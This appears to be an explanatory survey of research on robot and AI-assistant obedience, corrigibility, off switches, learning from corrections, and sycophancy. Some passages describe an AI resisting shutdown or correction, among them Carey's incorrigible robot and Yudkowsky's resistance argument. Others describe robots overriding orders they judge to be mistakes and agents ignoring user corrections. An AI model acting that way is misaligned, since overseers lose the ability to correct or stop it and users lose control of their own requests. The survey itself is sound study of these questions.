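Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study the general problem of a robot that can disregard an order. In each round, a person orders one of several actions, and the robot carries out either that action or a different one. Both want the best result for the person. The value of an action *a* is

value(a) = θ · φ(a)

where φ(a) lists the action's features, such as price or spiciness, and θ gives the weight that the person puts on each. The person knows θ but is only noisily rational, so some orders are mistakes. The robot has to learn θ from the orders.

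An obedient robot always does as it is told. Another kind of robot estimates the person's preferences, θ, from all their instructions so far and does whatever is best under that estimate. For example, if someone who has avoided chilli for months taps "extra hot" on a phone, the second robot may treat the tap as a mistake and order the mild version.

If the robot's model is right, it never does worse on average by acting on the posterior mean of θ than by obeying. Because value is a weighted sum of features, the expected value of an action is simply

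E[θ · φ(a) | orders] = E[θ | orders] · φ(a)

The robot can therefore find the action with the highest expected value by scoring every action with the average weights. The ordered action is among those scored, so the robot will pick a different action only if it scores higher.

Full obedience is the best policy only if the person never makes mistakes. An order from such a person rules out every set of preferences θ under which another action would have been better. The ordered action is therefore best under every remaining θ, and so under their average. If the person makes mistakes, a robot that learns θ will eventually recognise them and obey only the orders that are right. Milli and colleagues find that the robot eventually gains more from disobeying an error-prone person than a reliable one, but takes longer to do so because the error-prone person's orders are poorer evidence of θ.

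A robot that has only just met someone may rely too heavily on its prior. It can avoid this by ignoring the prior and using the *maximum likelihood* estimate, the θ that makes the orders most probable. After a single order, this is a θ under which that order was right, so the robot obeys unless no θ could justify the order. Milli and colleagues prove that the maximum likelihood robot follows the first order whenever any other robot that acts on an estimate of θ would. A robot that uses the posterior mean may refuse even a sensible first order if its prior is bad enough.

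The maximum likelihood robot also behaves the same way if it misjudges how often the person errs. That mistake multiplies all its estimated weights by the same number, which doesn't change the ranking of the actions. The same mistake can change the choice of a robot that uses the posterior mean, because it changes how much the orders count relative to the prior.

But the guarantee covers only the first order. In the dinner example, with denial rates of 30% and 90%, a maximum likelihood assistant would believe "I'm not vegetarian" if that was the first thing it heard. After seeing her choose two meat-free meals, it would compare 1 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 for "vegetarian" with 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.081 for "not vegetarian", and disbelieve her. It would have believed her if it had used the prior that 90% of people aren't vegetarian.

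### When the model leaves something out

These results change if the robot doesn't know about something the person cares about. Milli and colleagues simulated a maximum likelihood robot that chose from ten actions in each round. The person cared about ten features, and the researchers drew the features and their weights from a standard normal distribution. They set β to 2, which is equivalent to 0.5 in the earlier formula for noisy choices because their formula divides by β.

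When the researchers gave the robot extra features that the person didn't care about, it had more ways to make sense of an order, so it obeyed more often than with the correct model and still did better than an obedient robot. When they removed features that mattered, the robot could mistake a good order for a bad one, so it disobeyed too much and could do worse than if it had always obeyed.

Suppose our diner eats meat, which the assistant knows because she ordered steak last week. Tonight she is eating with a vegetarian friend. The assistant suggests the steakhouse, and she says, "No, the vegetarian place." Its model covers only her own tastes:

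| | Vegetarian restaurant | Steakhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the diner | 1 | 4 |
| Value to her friend | 4 | −6 |
| Total | 5 | −2 |

The assistant estimates that her choice would leave her 3 points worse off. If it treats her order as a slip and books the steakhouse, she and her companion lose 7 points between them. The more often it has seen her eat steak alone, the more confident it will be that she has made a mistake. If its model had included companions' tastes, even as something that seldom matters, her order would have made sense.

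Milli and colleagues propose a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, checks whether it would have chosen the same action if that order had been its only evidence. With a good model, a maximum likelihood robot's choice should nearly always match the order. If the choices often differ, the robot treats its model as incomplete and obeys from then on. Otherwise it starts acting on its estimate. In the simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

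It wouldn't detect the vegetarian friend, though. Each of the diner's orders makes sense separately, because a vegetarian would order from the vegetarian restaurant and a meat-eater from the steakhouse. The assistant would have to notice that the orders are inconsistent with each other.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a worse failure. Suppose a robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the robot always performs the bad one. During the test, the person keeps ordering the good action, and the robot appears to predict every order perfectly. It passes the test, then performs the bad action indefinitely. If the good action was to shut down, the robot will ignore the command to do so.

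### The off-switch game

A robot may also have a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the robot plans to book the steakhouse, which is worth 4 to a meat-eater and −6 to a vegetarian, while switching the robot off is worth 0. If P is the probability that the diner is vegetarian, booking at once is worth 4 − 10P on average. If the robot waits and the diner never makes mistakes, she will switch it off if she is vegetarian and let it book otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth 4 × (1 − P) on average, which is 6P more than booking at once. More generally, a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person, and it gains whenever its plan might be either good or bad for them.

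Real people make mistakes. The last column assumes that the diner makes the wrong decision 10% of the time:

| Probability of "vegetarian" | Book at once | Wait, she never errs | Wait, she errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 1.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 2.5% | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| 0% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

With these errors, the robot should stop waiting for her once P falls below about 7%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler isn't a good judge, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

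The game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that without this assumption, even a robot helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes act without asking. In their example, only the person knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two its file-deleting code is for. The combinations are equally likely and have these values:

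| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks whether to run the code, the person should refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which gives an average value of 1. The two of them do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. But if the assistant could tell the person which code it had, she could decide correctly every time, and the average would be 2. So if an assistant knows something the person doesn't and can share it, it should do so before treating her objection as a mistake.

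### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it is uncertain, so its reason for deferring disappears as it learns. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, but doesn't know which colour that is. People try to shut it down, pointing out that they know something it doesn't. The AI asks for their favourite colour, and once they answer, it no longer has a reason to defer to them.

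The AI's uncertainty didn't cover the thing it had got wrong. Similarly, an assistant could be sure that a diner is vegetarian and unsure only which of two vegetarian restaurants she prefers. It would listen carefully to her answer about the restaurants but disregard "I'm not vegetarian". Yudkowsky adds that an AI can foresee this, and may resist being switched off now so that it can finish learning and then act on what it has learned.

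Stuart Russell, who worked on both earlier papers about obedience and off switches, disagrees. He replies that an AI could become certain of something so wrong only if it had given the truth a probability of zero from the start. If it had missed the truth only slightly, so that people got 99.9% of the possible value, they would probably still be much better off than without it. Continuing to observe people instead of shutting down is also an action they might object to, so an uncertain AI should ask about that too.

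Yudkowsky answers that an AI will stop deferring when it no longer expects to learn anything useful, which may be long before it is certain. He also thinks that any rule for learning preferences that people can currently write would end up far from what people value. Alexander suggests that the dispute depends on whether an AI could have a wrong model of people's preferences that nobody can correct.

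Armstrong and Mindermann's proof gives some support to Yudkowsky, since it shows that behaviour alone can't remove all doubt about what people want. An AI that has learned everything it can will have to act on an average of the remaining possibilities. The proof doesn't show that this average will be disastrous. That depends on the prior and on how much power the AI has.

Carey shows how a single programming error could make an AI impossible to correct. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a misplaced minus sign makes the robot score the −50 as +54. The faulty robot always prefers the risky action, whatever people tell it, so there is a 5% chance of losing 50. This lowers the average outcome by 2.5, and because no other outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative.

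An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot expects to gain by ignoring it. If a separate mechanism enforces the switch, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But this fails if the robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown mechanism that engineers can check thoroughly, and a robot with no reason to bypass it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes this as a debate about whether treating a shutdown command as evidence is a feature or a bug.

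Carey's approach has little downside for an assistant that books dinners. If "stop" always stops a booking, the worst result is usually a missed table, and the assistant can still use its model of the diner to decide what to suggest next. The toddler's car is a harder case because stopping in traffic can be dangerous too.

### Pushing a robot's arm

People can object without speaking. In an example from *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a person pushes a robot arm because it is too close to her body. The robot's model includes height above the table but not distance from people, so the robot may wrongly infer that she wants the arm at a different height.

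*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that can detect when its model doesn't explain a person's push. Most methods fix β, the reliability of the person's choices, in advance, but this robot estimates it along with the person's preferences. If some preference in its model explains the push well, the estimated β is high and the robot learns from the push. If none does, the push looks almost random, so the estimated β is low and the robot hardly changes its estimate of the preferences.

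Twelve people tested this on a robot arm carrying a cup. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in two others. For each problem, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task and left it out in the other. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the right behaviour than one that learned from every push, but there was no significant difference when the feature was present. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes from the robot that estimated β, though they did not rate it significantly higher for completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

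The method can miss the problem when two features are correlated. In another test, people moved the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, which the robot's model didn't cover. Some of their routes also kept the cup away from a laptop, which the model did cover, so the robot inferred with high confidence that they were protecting the laptop. The method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a poor model of how people push, since either can produce a low β.

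Discounting a push is a sensible way to avoid learning the wrong lesson, but if the robot learns nothing, it goes back to its original route and the person has to push it again. Milli and colleagues instead have the robot obey when its model is poor. An assistant can combine the two approaches. If a diner rejects the steakhouse and the assistant can't identify why, it can cancel the booking without concluding that she dislikes steak.

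The assistant should then try to find out what it has missed. After a rejection, Grundy could only ask about reasons already in its model, but an open question such as "What's wrong with it?" might reveal the vegetarian friend. This matters most for people with unusual preferences. The assistant understands them least, so they will make more objections that it can't explain, and if it discounts all of those objections, it will go on ignoring these people.

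### How far one objection should reach

A refusal shows that something is wrong with a suggestion, but if the assistant made several inferences to reach it, the refusal may not show which one was wrong. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents Loci, a method for working this out. Each inference rules out some things the person might want. After a refusal, Loci assigns a probability to each possibility the refusal leaves open, including those the inferences had ruled out. The probability that an inference was wrong is the total probability of everything it ruled out.

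Suppose an assistant has inferred that a diner wants somewhere cheap and vegetarian, and she rejects the only restaurant that fits. The assistant now estimates a 50% probability that she wants a cheap restaurant that serves meat, 20% that she wants an expensive vegetarian one and 30% that she wants an expensive one that serves meat. So there is an 80% chance that "vegetarian" is wrong and a 50% chance that "cheap" is wrong. These add up to more than 100% because both could be wrong.

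The Loci method drops an inference that is very likely to be wrong, checks a doubtful one with the user and keeps the rest. Morosini and colleagues tested it on guessing games in which a small language model played both the assistant and the user. After a wrong guess, the assistant needed about 8 more exchanges on average to find the answer with Loci, compared with 20 when it checked the most recent inference first and 42 when it started again. The model was also worse than Loci at finding its own mistakes. The method assumes that the user wants one fixed thing from a known list, whereas a diner, for example, may have changed her mind.

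The assistant also has to decide how widely an objection applies. Suppose 10% of people dislike mushrooms and refuse every dish that contains them, while everyone else refuses half the dishes they are offered. When a diner refuses mushroom risotto, the probability that she dislikes mushrooms rises from 10% to only 18%. It reaches 31% after she refuses a second mushroom dish and 47% after a third. One refusal should therefore affect tonight's suggestion much more than next month's. If she says "I hate mushrooms", the assistant can apply the objection to all mushroom dishes straight away.

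Some assistants generalise too far. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests what happens when an assistant has stored a remark such as "prefers short, simple answers" and then gets an unrelated question. The assistant may leave out information the user needs to make a decision. *RLVF* (2024) studies how models can learn from spoken or written feedback without overgeneralising it. For instance, someone who asks for satire in political commentary presumably doesn't want it in a cover letter.

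An objection can also apply to more than the event that prompted it. As *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) points out, a user whose assistant sends a message too early may want it to ask before similar actions in future. Similar actions could reasonably include sending emails and calendar invitations, but perhaps not saving a draft.

### Assistants that ignore corrections

Even when a correction clearly applies, assistants often repeat the behaviour. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, collected 142 cases from real conversations in which a coding agent had done something that conflicted with a user's correction. They used these to build 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent deleted its temporary files. These are the average results for six models:

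| What the agent had | Checks it failed |
|---|---|
| No record of the corrections | 68% |
| A memory system that retrieved past corrections | 57.5% |
| All the corrections, written as rules | 45% |
| Relevant rules, with automatic checks | 30% |

Agents sometimes acknowledged a correction or repeated it in their plans, then failed to follow it. Forgetting therefore explains only part of the problem.

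Zhou and colleagues built TellOnce, a system that turns a user's corrections into rules. It decides whether each correction should apply beyond the current task, and where. It leaves a rule inactive if its meaning is unclear, and removes one only if the user explicitly withdraws it. The user's current instructions take priority over any rule. In tests with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol with TellOnce violated their preferences in 39% of checks on one set of tasks, compared with 81.5% for the best existing method. Claude Haiku 4.5 with TellOnce still violated them in 69% of checks.

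A correction can go out of date. *TEPA* (2026) tested agents on users whose preferences had reversed. A memory system that kept adding notes without removing old ones succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 84% for an agent with no memory. The old preference was still relevant to the request, so the system kept retrieving it. Removing outdated preferences raised the success rate, but only to about that of the agent with no memory.

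If the assistant ignores an objection, the person may have to repeat it. Suppose the diner says "I'm not vegetarian" a second time, and that 30% of vegetarians and 90% of other people would say this. If the two denials were independent evidence, the second would lower the probability that she is vegetarian from 29% to 12%. But a vegetarian who denies it once to avoid a fuss will probably deny it again. If people always repeated their first answer, the second denial would add no evidence about her diet. The assistant would learn more if she first said it at a business dinner and later at home, where she had less reason to hide being vegetarian.

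Her repeated objection does show that the assistant hasn't responded adequately. It should stop acting on the inference she has now rejected twice, whatever it still believes about her diet.

### When yielding becomes sycophancy

An assistant can also give in too easily. *PairPref* (2026) distinguishes sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's beliefs at the expense of truth, from the question of whether a preference applies to the current situation. An assistant that books a steakhouse after a diner says she isn't vegetarian is accepting her word about something she is in a good position to know. It would be sycophantic to agree with her if she insisted that a risotto made with chicken stock is vegetarian.

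Most tests of sycophancy involve facts. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and then challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Let *a* be the share of first answers that were right, *k* the share of right answers that the model abandoned and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrected. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

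The challenge therefore helps when *a* is below c / (c + k).

With room for only a short reply, one model, Qwen3-4B, abandoned 8% of its right answers and corrected 12% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. With room for about ten times as much text, it abandoned 14% and corrected 43%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Its first answers were right 66% of the time. With the same 14% and 43% rates, a model whose first answers were right more than 76% of the time would have lost accuracy by reconsidering.

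Lee's challenge contained no information, so the models could improve only by reconsidering their answers. A diner who says "I'm not vegetarian" gives the assistant evidence about their diet. If the assistant contradicted everyone who said this after two meat-free orders, it would be right only 29% of the time, even with the more sceptical of the two models of the diner. It should therefore accept the correction, though it may still favour a restaurant with good vegetarian dishes.

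Making a model less likely to give in to objections may also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. When Lee adjusted Qwen3-4B's internal activity so that it never abandoned a right answer, the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 14% to 1.5%. The model had to answer without reasoning first in that test, and Lee found signs that the two tendencies are separate when it can reason.

An apology doesn't reliably show that a model has changed its answer. When allowed to write a full reply, another of the models, OLMo-2 7B, began 80% of its replies to general-knowledge questions by conceding to the user, but abandoned only 20% of its right answers. A diner who hears "You're right, I'm sorry" can't tell whether the assistant has accepted her correction until it makes its next suggestion.
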